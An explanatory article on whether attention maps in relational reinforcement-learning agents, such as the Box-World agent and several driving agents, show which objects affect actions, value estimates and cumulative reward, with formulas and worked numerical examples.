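# Do attention weights in relational reinforcement-learning agents show which objects drive cumulative reward?

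## How a relational agent computes its attention weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, interacts with an environment and learns by trial and error how best to make a sequence of decisions (Li, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A relational agent splits what it observes into parts, computes how each part relates to every other part, and uses the result to choose an action. It often computes these relations with self-attention, which produces a table of numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, as an intermediate step. Researchers often draw this table over the scene as an attention map and read it as showing which objects mattered. Whether the map supports that reading depends on how the agent computes the weights and uses them to choose an action.

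At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation of it, for instance the current screen of a game. The agent's policy turns the observation into a probability for each available action. The agent takes one, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The return is the cumulative reward from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

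$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 that is 50 steps ahead counts for about 6.05. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which predicts the return from the current state and can differ from the return the agent actually receives. Actor-critic training uses this estimate to make an action more likely when the outcome is better than predicted and less likely when it is worse.

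The idea of describing a state through objects and their relations predates deep learning. In the late 1990s, researchers in relational reinforcement learning wrote states and policies in first-order logic. For example, above(S, A, B) recorded that block A was above block B in state S, and the same predicate could be used for blocks C and D. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, built at DeepMind, receives pixels rather than logical statements. It turns the pixels into a set of entities, each a vector of numbers, and learns one function that it applies to every pair. The conference version is *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases* (Zambaldi et al., 2019).

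### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed a game called Box-World to test the agent. It is a room of 12 by 12 pixels that holds the agent (one dark grey pixel), keys and locked boxes. A loose key is a coloured pixel with no other coloured pixel beside it, and the agent picks it up by walking over it. A box is a pair of adjacent pixels. The right pixel is the lock and has the same colour as the key that opens it. The left pixel shows the content, which the agent can't reach until it walks over the lock with a matching key. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains the gem, a white pixel. Each key works once, and the key the agent is holding appears in the top-left corner of the image. The agent's four actions are single steps up, down, left and right.

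Collecting the gem earns +10, and opening a box on the path to the gem earns +1. Opening a distractor box, which is on a branch that never reaches the gem, earns −1. The level ends when the agent collects the gem or opens a distractor. *Box-World*, a public re-implementation by HTYISABUG, sets the reward of every other step to 0. An agent that opens one box on the correct path and then a distractor therefore finishes with an undiscounted return of 0, the same as an agent that never moves.

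The arrangement of the branches makes the task difficult. Suppose the agent holds a blue key and the room contains two boxes with blue locks. One holds a green key, and a green lock guards the gem. The other holds a red key, which does not lead to the gem. Opening the first box gives a reward of +1 and keeps the gem within reach, while opening the second gives −1 and ends the level. Zambaldi and colleagues call this forward branching. The contents of locked boxes are visible, so the agent has all the information it needs, but it must trace the chain from lock to content to the next lock before it uses the key. They also tried backward branching, in which any given key opens only one box, so the agent can always go to the matching lock without planning. Under forward branching, good and bad locks can both match the key's colour, so an attention map with strong arrows from a key to every lock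 of its colour would not distinguish them.

A generator builds each level from a new random tree of boxes and scatters the objects over the room. In training, the path to the gem was one to four boxes long, with up to four distractor branches. Each distractor branch was one box long in one variant of the task and three boxes long in the other. An agent that moves at random solves 2.3% of the levels with a path of one box and 0.0% of those with a path of four. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) uses a version with a 20-by-20 room.

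### From pixels to entities

The observation first passes through two convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters over the image. The first layer has 12 filters and the second has 24. Each filter covers 2 by 2 cells and moves one cell at a time. The output is a grid with 24 numbers in each cell. The network then appends the cell's horizontal and vertical position, each scaled from −1 to 1, and treats each cell, with its 26 numbers, as one entity.

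Zambaldi and colleagues do not specify the padding at the image border, so the number of entities $N$ is uncertain. For a 12 by 12 image, $N$ is 144 if the layers preserve the image size, or 100 if there is no padding and the grid shrinks to 10 by 10. Most of these entities are patches of empty floor. Because two 2 by 2 filters are applied in succession, each cell draws on a 3 by 3 patch of pixels. One entity can therefore cover a lock, the content beside it and the agent at once, and one key can appear in as many as nine entities. In captions, attention from "the key" to "the lock" is shorthand for attention between grid cells.

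Other agents start from real objects. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, read a list of objects from the memory of Atari games and give their network one vector per object, containing the object's type, position and velocity. With positions in screen coordinates, their agent reached an aggregate score of 0.54 over 13 games, where 1 is about human level. The same network scored 1.10 when they expressed each position and velocity relative to one chosen object, usually the player's figure.

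### One attention block

Write $e_i$ for the vector of entity $i$, with $i$ running from 1 to $N$. The network multiplies each $e_i$ by three learned matrices and obtains three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. (These keys have nothing to do with the coloured keys of the game, and a value vector is not a value estimate.) It then normalises the numbers within each of the three vectors to mean 0 and variance 1. The query of entity $i$ meets the key of every entity $j$ in a dot product, that is, the network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

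$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number $d$ is the length of the key vectors, 64 in the Box-World agent, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The number $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that entity $j$'s value vector has in the mixture $a_i$ formed for entity $i$. Stacking the queries, keys, values and mixtures of all entities as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $A$ gives the compact form

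$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns exchanged and the softmax works on each row separately. The matrix of weights has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, so 144 entities yield 20,736 weights. Zambaldi and colleagues looked at selected rows, those that belong to relevant objects.

Normalisation limits the scores unless it also includes a learned rescaling. A vector of 64 entries with mean 0 and variance 1 has length 8, so the dot product of two such vectors lies between −64 and 64, and the score lies between −8 and 8. The exponential is nearly nine million times larger at 8 than at −8, so a row of weights can be almost uniform or put nearly all its weight on one entity.

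All this happens in two to four attention heads at once. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, and so its own table of weights. The network joins the mixtures of all heads end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, $f$, which brings the result back to the size of $e_i$. It then adds the old vector (the residual connection) and normalises the sum:

$$\tilde e_i = \mathrm{norm}\big(e_i + f(a_i^1, \dots, a_i^H)\big)$$

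$H$ is the number of heads and $\tilde e_i$ is the updated entity. The residual connection carries the entity's own earlier content into $\tilde e_i$ without applying any attention weight to it.

One such pass is an attention block. The agent can apply the block several times with the same learned matrices, using the updated entities as the new input each time, so that information can travel along a chain. In the example with the blue key, a first pass can carry information about the gem to the cells around the green key, and a second pass can carry it from there to the blue key's cell. The results of Zambaldi and colleagues are consistent with this. One block was enough for top performance when distractor branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more. With enough blocks, the agent solved over 98% of levels in both variants, while a control agent with extra convolutional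 layers instead of attention blocks solved less than 75%.

### One row worked by hand

This example has one attention head, with $d = 4$, and three entities: a cell over a blue key (entity 1), a cell over a blue lock (entity 2) and a cell over the agent's pixel (entity 3). The query of entity 1 is $q_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. The numbers are invented, but every vector has mean 0 and variance 1, as the agent's normalisation requires.

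| Entity $j$ | Key vector $k_j$ | $q_1 \cdot k_j$ | Score $s_{1j}$ | $e^{s_{1j}}$ | Weight $w_{1j}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (blue key) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.117 |
| 2 (blue lock) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.867 |
| 3 (agent) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −4 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.016 |

The exponentials sum to 8.524, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If the value vectors are $v_1 = (1, -1, -1, 1)$, $v_2 = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ and $v_3 = (-1, 1, 1, -1)$, the mixture for entity 1 is $a_1 = (0.97, -0.97, 0.77, -0.77)$, which is close to the lock's value vector.

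On a map, this row would appear as a bold arrow from the key to the lock. It shows what the network mixes into the key's cell and in what proportions, but not which way the agent will step. It also doesn't determine the other rows. The weight from lock to key, $w_{21}$, is computed from $q_2$ and $k_1$, neither of which was used to compute $w_{12}$, so it can be large or small whatever $w_{12}$ is.

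### From entities to an action

After the last block, the agent has $N$ vectors but must make a single decision. Zambaldi and colleagues reduce the vectors to one by feature-wise max-pooling, which keeps the largest value of each of the 26 features across all entities. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, writes this as a second set of weights, one per entity and feature, equal to 1 where the entity has the largest value and 0 elsewhere.

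To continue the example, suppose the three updated entities are (1, −1, 1, −1) for the key, (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) for the lock and (−1, 1, −1, 1) for the agent. Max-pooling returns (1.41, 1, 1, 1). The lock supplies the first feature, the key the third, and the agent's cell the other two. The entity whose attention row is computed above therefore supplies one of the four numbers. The real agent has 26 features per entity, so (ties aside) at most 26 of its 100 or 144 entities pass a feature directly to the next stage. The others can still influence the decision if attention mixed their content into an entity that supplied a maximum. An attention map shows this mixing, but not which entities' features max-pooling passes on to the policy.

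The pooled vector goes through four fully connected layers, and a final linear layer then outputs five numbers. Four become the probabilities of the four moves, and the fifth is the value estimate, a forecast of return. Both outputs depend on the same attention weights, so the attention matrix does not show whether a weight affected the choice of move or only the value estimate. Training adjusts the matrices that produce the attention weights only to improve the policy and the value estimate, and does not correct the weights directly.

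Zambaldi and colleagues also built a version of the agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which many actions need a position on the screen. This version uses an 8 by 8 grid, in which each cell combines the matching pieces of the main screen and overview map with a memory of earlier frames. The agent chooses its action using the max-pooled vector, as in Box-World, but computes the screen position from the full grid of updated entities, without pooling.

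Brothers compared four ways of pooling on top of the same network in a small Box-World of 7 by 7 cells, and the choice affected learning. Max-pooling learned fastest and performed best when the input held only the real objects, at most eight vectors, but came last when it held every pixel, 50 vectors. Brothers's explanation is that the gem is white, which has the highest possible value in every colour channel and so suits an operation that takes maxima, while the light grey floor is close to white and interferes. The networks in this test were only six numbers wide, though, and in Brothers's other experiments wider networks depended less on the pooling method. The 2018 agent, whose network was 26 numbers wide, pooled over every cell of a larger room and still solved nearly all its levels.

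### Agents with an output token

The agent of Derstroff and colleagues pools the updated entities by averaging them, so each object contributes equally. Other designs add an output token, an extra vector that attends to the objects like any other entity, and the network computes its output from that token alone. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent of this kind, named STICA. It has separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, each with its own token, and the first row of each attention matrix belongs to that token. The robot-control policy in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation ?* (2025) likewise adds a learnable action token to the object vectors of the last few video frames.

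In such a design, one row of the matrix gives the share of each object's value vector in the mixture from which the network computes the action, with no max-pooling between that mixture and the decision. In the 2018 agent, all rows describe only exchanges between parts of the scene, including the rows behind its best-known map, in which keys attend mostly to the locks they open. A weight of 0.87 from key to lock in that agent is therefore a different quantity from a weight of 0.87 from action token to lock in STICA, even if both appear as bright lines in a picture.

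An agent may have several output rows that need to be combined. PlanT 2.0, a driving planner that learned by imitating a rule-based expert driver and not from reward, has 28 output tokens, eight for the car's positions at successive moments and 20 for the shape of its path. To get one attention score per object, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, combined the weights of eight layers with eight heads each and then added up 22 rows, because only two of the position tokens determine the planned speed, while all 20 path tokens determine the steering. They call the result an object's contribution, meaning how strongly the network routes information from the object into the output tokens, not the object's causal effect on those tokens' values.

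## What published attention maps showed and what they were taken to prove

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez say only that their scores measure how a network routes information. Others have drawn stronger conclusions from attention weights. To judge these conclusions, it helps to separate what was observed from what was inferred, and then check whether the inference was tested. For example, researchers might observe that a driving agent's attention weight on a car to the left rises as the car approaches, and infer that the agent brakes because of that car. To test this, they could hide the car from the agent and check whether the agent still brakes. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did intervene on the objects around PlanT 2.0, but most researchers who publish attention maps have offered other evidence, such as a comparison of scores between two agents.

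### Keys and locks in Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues drew the attention weights from each object on the path to the gem as arrows over one example level, with fainter arrows for smaller weights. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent's own pixel. They thought this might help the agent navigate by giving it a measure of relative position. They described these patterns in words and gave no average weights over many levels, so it is hard to say how regular the patterns were.

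In the ordinary version of the game, a key and the lock it opens have the same colour, so the network receives the same three numbers for both. It could link keys to locks by matching colours, without having learned anything about opening boxes. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with one-hot inputs, in which each type of object is a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position. These lists don't indicate which key opens which lock, so the agent has to learn the pairings from play. Keys still attended to the locks they could open, and locks attended to the keys that open them. All the objects attended to the agent's location, and the agent and the gem attended to each other and to themselves.

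The repeated experiment rules out shared colour as the only explanation of the link. It does not show whether the agent uses the link to choose a move, because Zambaldi and colleagues changed how the game encodes its objects rather than hiding an object from a trained agent or altering one of its weights.

They concluded only that the weights "reflect the options available to the agent once a key is collected". Some of those options can be bad, since under forward branching a key can also open a lock on a distractor branch. A head that links each key to every lock it can open gives weight to both good and bad locks. The agent has to distinguish them elsewhere, for example in another head, in a later pass through the attention block or in the layers after pooling.

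Zambaldi et al. went further in the abstract of the 2019 conference version, writing that the learned representations reflected "important structure about the problem and the agent's intentions". The link between keys and locks supports the claim about structure. The claim about intentions would need further evidence, for instance that the weights predict which of two matching locks the agent will walk to next. The 2018 analysis does not test this.

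The other evidence from Box-World is behavioural. Zambaldi and colleagues compared the relational agent with the convolutional control agent on levels like those in training, and then on two kinds of level that neither had trained on.

| Levels | Relational agent solved | Control agent solved |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training (path of 1 to 4 boxes) | over 98% | under 75% |
| Longer paths (6, 8 or 10 boxes) | over 88% | 5% with 6 boxes, 0% with 8 or 10 |
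| New key-lock pairs on the path | 97% | 13% |

The pairs in the last row had appeared during training, but only on distractor branches. An agent that had memorised which pairs lead to reward would have avoided them. The relational agent opened them when they lay on the path to the goal, which suggests that it had learned a general rule about keys and locks.

These results show that a network with attention blocks learned a more general solution than one particular network without them. The agent might have used its key-to-lock weights to choose which lock to open, and the map is consistent with that, but an agent that chose locks in some other way could have reached the same solve rates.

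In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) later trained an agent without attention on Box-World. It runs stacked convolutional layers with a memory several times before each move. After 200 million steps, it solved about 80% of levels, compared with about 50% for the best residual convolutional network and under 10% for the relational agent. The relational agent can learn the task well with more training, and several methods eventually reached near-perfect scores. Since an agent can solve Box-World without key-to-lock weights, a high solve rate is weak evidence that the relational agent depends on them. The gap between 98% and 75% also depends partly on which convolutional network serves as the control.

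For StarCraft II, Zambaldi and colleagues reported scores but no comparable analysis of the weights. They trained both the relational agent and the control on seven mini-games. In a battle with two types of enemy unit, the relational agent scored 736 and the control scored 602. The scores were closer in the other games, and the control was ahead at collecting minerals and gas (5,055 to 4,906). The relational agent beat a human grandmaster's scores in four games, and the control did so in two of those four. The evidence that attention followed the structure of the task therefore comes from Box-World, a game designed around a single relation.

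*Relational-Grid-World* (2020) includes another Box-World map, from one head in one random level. The agent's cell attended strongly to a loose red key and to itself, but also to empty cells around both. The paper attributes the attention to empty cells to convolutional filters that cover more than one cell, and predicts that it will vanish with further training. There is reason to doubt this guess, because if a neighbouring cell's features contain the key's colour, the network can read the colour from there just as well, and training does not penalise this.

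Some later descriptions of attention maps use explicitly causal language. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* equates task-relevant objects with causal ones when describing STICA's maps.

### Driving agents

Some driving agents compute only one row of weights per head, for the agent's own car, so their weights affect the decision more directly than those in Box-World. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, trained such an agent to cross a four-way junction in simulated traffic, with up to 15 vehicles in view. The agent can slow down, speed up or do neither, and its network estimates the return that would follow each action. Its reward is 1 for driving at full speed, −5 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

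Leurent and Mercat trained the agent 120 times with different random seeds. On average, it earned more reward than two similarly sized networks without attention. One of those drove fast and crashed often, and the other waited until the junction had emptied. This is again a comparison of architectures, though with far more training runs than usual.

In the attention maps, a line connected the agent's car to every other vehicle, with thicker lines for larger weights. One attention head put its weight on cars coming from the left and the other on cars in front or to the right. Weights tended to rise as cars came closer. In one scene, the agent had stopped for a car whose destination was still unclear. As soon as that car's heading showed it was turning right, the weight on it dropped and the agent accelerated.

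The timing suggests that the agent accelerated because the weight fell, but the turning car's change of heading could also have raised the estimate for accelerating through the value vector, even if the weight had stayed the same. The network computes both the car's key vector and its value vector from inputs that include its heading. Separating the two explanations would require holding the weight fixed while the car turns. Leurent and Mercat claimed only that the patterns can be "visualised and qualitatively interpreted", and they reported no test that removed a vehicle or changed a weight.

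When the other cars had passed, the weight went to the agent's own car. The weights in a row always sum to 1, so it had to go somewhere. Dahra (2025), in *Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture*, retrained the agent with four heads and found that all four put weight on its own car at every step. Dahra also used integrated gradients to measure how much each input number contributed to the network's outputs. That analysis ranked features such as position and heading rather than individual vehicles, so it can't confirm or refute the lines on the map.

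Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) made a stronger claim about a similar agent on a simulated three-lane highway. In *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, they wrote that features with high attention weights are important and "decisive in generating the policy". Their agent receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to six neighbours, and controls throttle and steering. They first trained it to imitate a network without attention, then continued with reinforcement learning.

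Part of their evidence is that, in the ten seconds before a lane change, the leading car in the target lane tended to receive more weight when it was closer. They also plotted one change from the right lane to the middle lane. The weight on the car ahead in the middle lane rose until the agent moved over, while the weight on the car ahead in the right lane fell. In their explanation, the agent needs to watch the car in the right lane less once the agent starts to leave that lane.

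The arithmetic of the softmax could explain the fall more simply. Suppose the exponentials of three cars' scores are 3, 1 and 1, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the second car's exponential rises to 6, the weights become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The first car's weight has halved although its score has not changed.

Wan and colleagues also drew causal graphs, which look more like a test. They used Iterative Causal Discovery, an algorithm that infers possible causal links by checking which variables remain correlated after it accounts for the others. They concluded that cars in the target lane influence the agent's lane changes. But they computed the correlations from the attention matrix $A$ itself:

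$$C = AA^{\top}, \qquad \rho_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sqrt{C_{ii}\,C_{jj}}}$$

The variables in the graph are therefore the vehicles' attention weights, not throttle or steering. A link between the agent's car and the car ahead in the left lane describes how their weights vary together. Wan and colleagues used the agent's actions only to find and sort the lane changes, so the graph cannot show that a neighbouring car changed an action. They also did not remove a car to see what the agent would do without it.

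The driving results give mixed support even for the architecture. Agents with attention were generally within a second of a collision more often than the network without it, but the version with two attention heads travelled farthest without a crash.

### Changing the reward function

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) examined how the reward affects attention weights by comparing three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different reward functions. The "basic" reward penalises only collisions, running red lights and leaving the road. The "minimal" reward adds a bonus for progress and a penalty for leaving the planned route. The "complete" reward adds terms for comfort and the speed limit, and a penalty that grows as a collision gets closer.

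The network reads 280 input tokens, 10 of which describe the planned route, so evenly spread attention would give the route 3.6%. The route received 7.1% in the basic agent, 33.5% in the minimal agent and 16.4% in the complete agent. The last two figures come from 50 recorded traffic scenes, but the first comes from only three. All three reward functions produced agents with similar accuracy, between 96.7% and 97.4%, so agents can drive about equally well while distributing their attention very differently.

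Benabdelouahad and colleagues changed the reward function and measured the attention, and their results support the claim that the reward function shapes the attention weights. The experiment doesn't show which objects drive the return, because that would require changing an object and measuring the reward. The researchers say they "sidestep the faithfulness debate". The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the collision penalty, because the complete reward adds comfort and speed terms along with it.

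They also checked whether attention to other road users rises with the risk of a collision. For the complete agent, the correlation was only 0.09 when they pooled all moments from all scenes. Scenes differ in their usual levels of risk and attention, which hides changes within a scene. The correlation within each scene averaged 0.29 across the 31 scenes where risk varied enough. In the 16 scenes with a correlation above 0.3, attention to other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. Those scenes were selected for their higher correlations, so the size of the rise is not representative of the agent's driving in general.

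The percentages are a reason not to read attention weights as a ranking of importance. All three reward functions penalise collisions, yet other road users received less than 14% of the attention in those 16 scenes, even when a collision was close. They make up 14% of the input tokens, so this was less than an even share.

### Maps that do not match what people see

In *Learning to Explain* (IJCAI 2025), Ji, Li and colleagues argued that the explanations of relational agents often fail to match how people understand a game. Their example was a frame from the platform game CoinRun, which contains a hero, a dinosaur and a slime. They coloured each patch of the image by the concept the agent associated with it. For a relational agent, the colours were scattered and did not line up with the figures. They attributed this to a lack of supervision, since ordinary training does not teach an agent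 which concept belongs to which figure.

The evidence for relational agents is thin, consisting of one frame and an argument. Ji and colleagues also ran a study with 30 participants that compared their own agent, Concept-PPO, with two kinds of saliency map and with the attention-based Atari agent of Mott and colleagues (2019). The study did not include Zambaldi and colleagues' agent. Participants said which things in a game they considered important, and then what each map seemed to highlight. For each of the four heads in Mott's agent, 32% to 43% of participants could not tell what the head focused on in Pong.

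Answers of this kind measure whether a map is plausible, and an implausible map can still be faithful. In the same study, 10.7% of participants considered the score board important in Pong, but 67.9% thought that one of the saliency maps highlighted it. That map is made by disturbing parts of the image and recording how the network's output changes. If the map is accurate, the agent did respond to the score board, even though few participants considered it important. Concept-PPO agreed best with the participants' choices, but Ji and colleagues had trained it to match human-annotated explanations. Their results are a reason to doubt that relational agents' maps are easy to read, but they don't settle whether a large weight goes with a large effect.

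### Adding inputs that cannot help

In most games, nobody knows beforehand which objects an agent should depend on. Bramlage and Cortese (2021), in *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning*, added decoys so that part of the answer would be known. Their agent plays three Atari games using named features, such as the ball's horizontal position, instead of pixels. Pong has 8 of these features, DemonAttack 10 and Asteroids 41, and the agent receives their values for the last four time steps. Each entity is one property of an object at one time step, so a single ball appears as several entities.

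For the decoys, Bramlage and Cortese ran one or three extra copies of the same game, with a separate agent playing them, and appended their features to the input. They shuffled the order of the features at the start of each training run. A decoy ball moves much like the real one, but its position contains nothing that could help the agent score. A map with large weights on decoys would therefore be a bad guide to what matters in the game. (It could still be a faithful account of an agent that had learned to react to the wrong ball.)

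The agent coped well with the decoys, and Bramlage and Cortese report that its maps separated the relevant features from these copies, but they don't give the share of weight that went to the decoys. A deep convolutional network without attention scored nearly as high as the agent in the harder games with more decoys, so resistance to decoys does not depend on an attention map. Testing with decoys can reveal that a map highlights useless inputs, but it can't determine whether the ball should rank above the paddle, or by how much.

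Two of their other experiments, without decoys, help show whether a sensible-looking map indicates good play. One version of the agent could weight single features but not mix them. Its map for Pong still highlighted most of the relevant features, but the agent improved only slightly at Pong and did poorly at the other two games.

In another version, the weights depended only on which feature occupied each input position, not on the feature's current value. After training, this agent's map was the same in every frame, but its scores still tended to be close to the full agent's. The fixed weights multiplied value vectors that carried the ball's current position to the policy, so the agent could respond to the ball without any change in the map.

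## Deciding what "drives reward" is to mean

In Bramlage and Cortese's version with fixed weights, the agent could follow the ball while its attention map stayed the same in every frame. Whether that makes the map wrong depends on what a reader takes it to show. Someone who says that a lock "matters" to an agent might mean that the lock has a large attention weight, or that if the agent couldn't see the lock, it would act differently, predict a lower return, or collect less reward. Each of these four claims can be true while the others are false, so whoever designs a test has to pick one and state it in a form that could turn out wrong.

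The last three match the behaviour, predictions and outcomes that Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Behaviour is how the agent acts. Outcomes are what follows from its actions, such as the expected return, and predictions are estimates of those outcomes. Beechey et al. argue that earlier explanations of reinforcement-learning agents often left it unclear which of the three they explained.

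### Four quantities

Let $o$ be an observation and $o_{-k}$ the same observation with object $k$ hidden from the agent. The attention weight on object $k$, $w^{h}_{ik}(o)$, is the share of its value vector in the mixture that attention head $h$ forms for entity $i$. A claim about the weight on an object therefore needs to specify $i$ and $h$, as well as the pass through the attention block if there are several. The weight is computed from $o$ alone, with the object present, and involves no comparison with $o_{-k}$.

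The action effect compares the agent's action probabilities with and without the object, using the total variation distance:

$$\Delta^{\pi}_k(o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\,\pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid o_{-k})\,\big|$$

The action effect is 0 if hiding the object changes nothing and 1 if the agent switches entirely to actions it would never have taken before. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions. An action effect of 0.3 therefore means that the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, when the object is hidden, is 30 percentage points.

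The value effect is the change in the agent's own estimate of return, $\hat V$:

$$\Delta^{V}_k(o) = \hat V(o) - \hat V(o_{-k})$$

The return effect is the change in the return that the agent actually obtains from a starting state $s_0$ when the object stays hidden for the whole episode:

$$\Delta^{G}_k(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_0 \mid s_0,\ k \text{ visible}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_0 \mid s_0,\ k \text{ hidden}\big]$$

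The expectation averages over chance in the agent's choices and in the game. A positive return effect means the agent earns more reward on average when it can see the object. Computing the first three quantities takes only one or two runs of the network on a single frame, but estimating the fourth usually takes many episodes of play.

Only the return effect measures whether an object "drives cumulative reward", and its definition must specify whether later rewards are discounted. An object that only sends the agent on a detour in Box-World has no effect on the undiscounted return, because ordinary steps earn 0. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zambaldi and colleagues used in training, a ten-step detour lowers the value of all later rewards by nearly 10%.

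### Two locks with nearly equal weights

This Box-World scene and its numbers are invented. The agent holds a key that fits two locks. The correct lock guards the gem, so opening it leads to a total reward of 11. The other lock belongs to a distractor box, which carries a penalty of 1. In the head that links keys to locks, the key's row has a weight of 0.48 on the correct lock and 0.46 on the distractor.

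With both locks visible, the agent opens the correct one 95% of the time and the distractor 5% of the time. Its expected undiscounted return is $0.95 \times 11 - 0.05 = 10.40$. If we hide the distractor, the agent opens the correct lock 99% of the time and the distractor, which is still there, 1% of the time. Its expected return is then $0.99 \times 11 - 0.01 = 10.88$. If we hide the correct lock instead, the agent opens the distractor 90% of the time and otherwise opens nothing, so its expected return is −0.90.

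To calculate an action effect, we can treat the choice between the correct lock, the distractor and neither as a single action. Hiding the correct lock changes the probabilities of these three options from (0.95, 0.05, 0) to (0, 0.90, 0.10). The action effect is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.95.

| | Correct lock | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight from the key | 0.48 | 0.46 |
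| Action effect | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Expected return with this lock hidden | −0.90 | 10.88 |
| Return effect | +11.30 | −0.48 |

The weights differ by about 4%, but the effects on return have opposite signs, and one is more than 23 times the size of the other. An attention weight can't be negative, so a map of weights can't distinguish an object that helps the agent from one that hinders it.

Whether the attention map has failed depends on the claim it is used to support. In this scene, the object with the largest weight does have the largest return effect, and its weight is 0.02 above the next largest. But the weights are not proportional to return effects, since that would give the distractor an effect of about +10.8. The weights may still be sensible as part of the computation. An agent choosing between two matching locks needs information about both, and it may need to give the distractor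 a weight of 0.46 in order to reject it.

Negative effects also appear in calculations on simple simulated tasks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) examines a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. In one state, before the taxi has picked up the passenger, seeing the destination lowers the expected return. If the agent sees the destination but not the passenger's location, it becomes more likely to wrongly drive to the destination.

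The invented numbers don't determine the value effects, because the value estimate can be wrong when an object is missing. Suppose the agent learned to predict undiscounted return and estimates 10.40 with everything visible, but still estimates 6 with the correct lock hidden. The value effect would be 4.40, well under half of the return effect.

### How the three effects come apart

Beechey and colleagues show that an object can change an action without changing the return, using the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. Each action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 10. At the first junction, the sign points right, but a left turn also reaches the destination by a route of the same length. At the second junction, the sign points left, and a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

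Suppose the car follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and otherwise turns at random. Hiding the arrow has an action effect of 0.5 at both junctions, but the return effects differ. At the first junction, the expected return is 8 with or without the arrow, so the return effect is 0. At the second, the expected return falls from 9 to 4, the average of 9 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one, so the return effect is 5.

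A value effect can mislead in both directions. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues describe a small grid where moving north is the best action in every square. Two squares are worth 8 and the two above them are worth 9. An agent that can't see its vertical coordinate could be in either row, so its average prediction is 8.5. If it is in the lower row, seeing the coordinate lowers the prediction by 0.5. The agent goes north with or without the coordinate and collects 8, so the return effect is 0.

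In their noughts-and-crosses example, by contrast, hiding squares can change the result of the game without changing the agent's value estimate. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is 0 in every position, whichever squares we hide, and all the value effects are 0. But the opponent has two marks in a line, and an agent that can't see them may fail to block the third and lose.

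A proof in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) does connect action effects to return. If altering the observations changes the action probabilities by a total variation of at most $D$ in any state, the expected return falls by at most $\alpha D$, where

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward for a single step. Hiding an object that never changes the action probabilities therefore costs nothing. For anything else, the bound is too loose to be of much use here. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest reward of 10, $\alpha$ is about 198,000, while an agent can collect at most 14 in any of the Box-World training levels.

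### Hiding an object and removing it

Hiding an object changes what the agent sees but not the world itself. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* gives the standard formal version, in which the agent picks its action from an altered observation, but the next state depends on the true state and that action. Removing an object also changes the world, and therefore what can happen to any agent in it.

An agent that moves at random in Box-World ignores its observations, so hiding an object from it has no effect. It still solves a few of the easiest levels by chance, but it would solve none if we removed the box with the gem. Removing the box therefore shows that it is necessary for the reward, but not that the agent uses it to decide anything.

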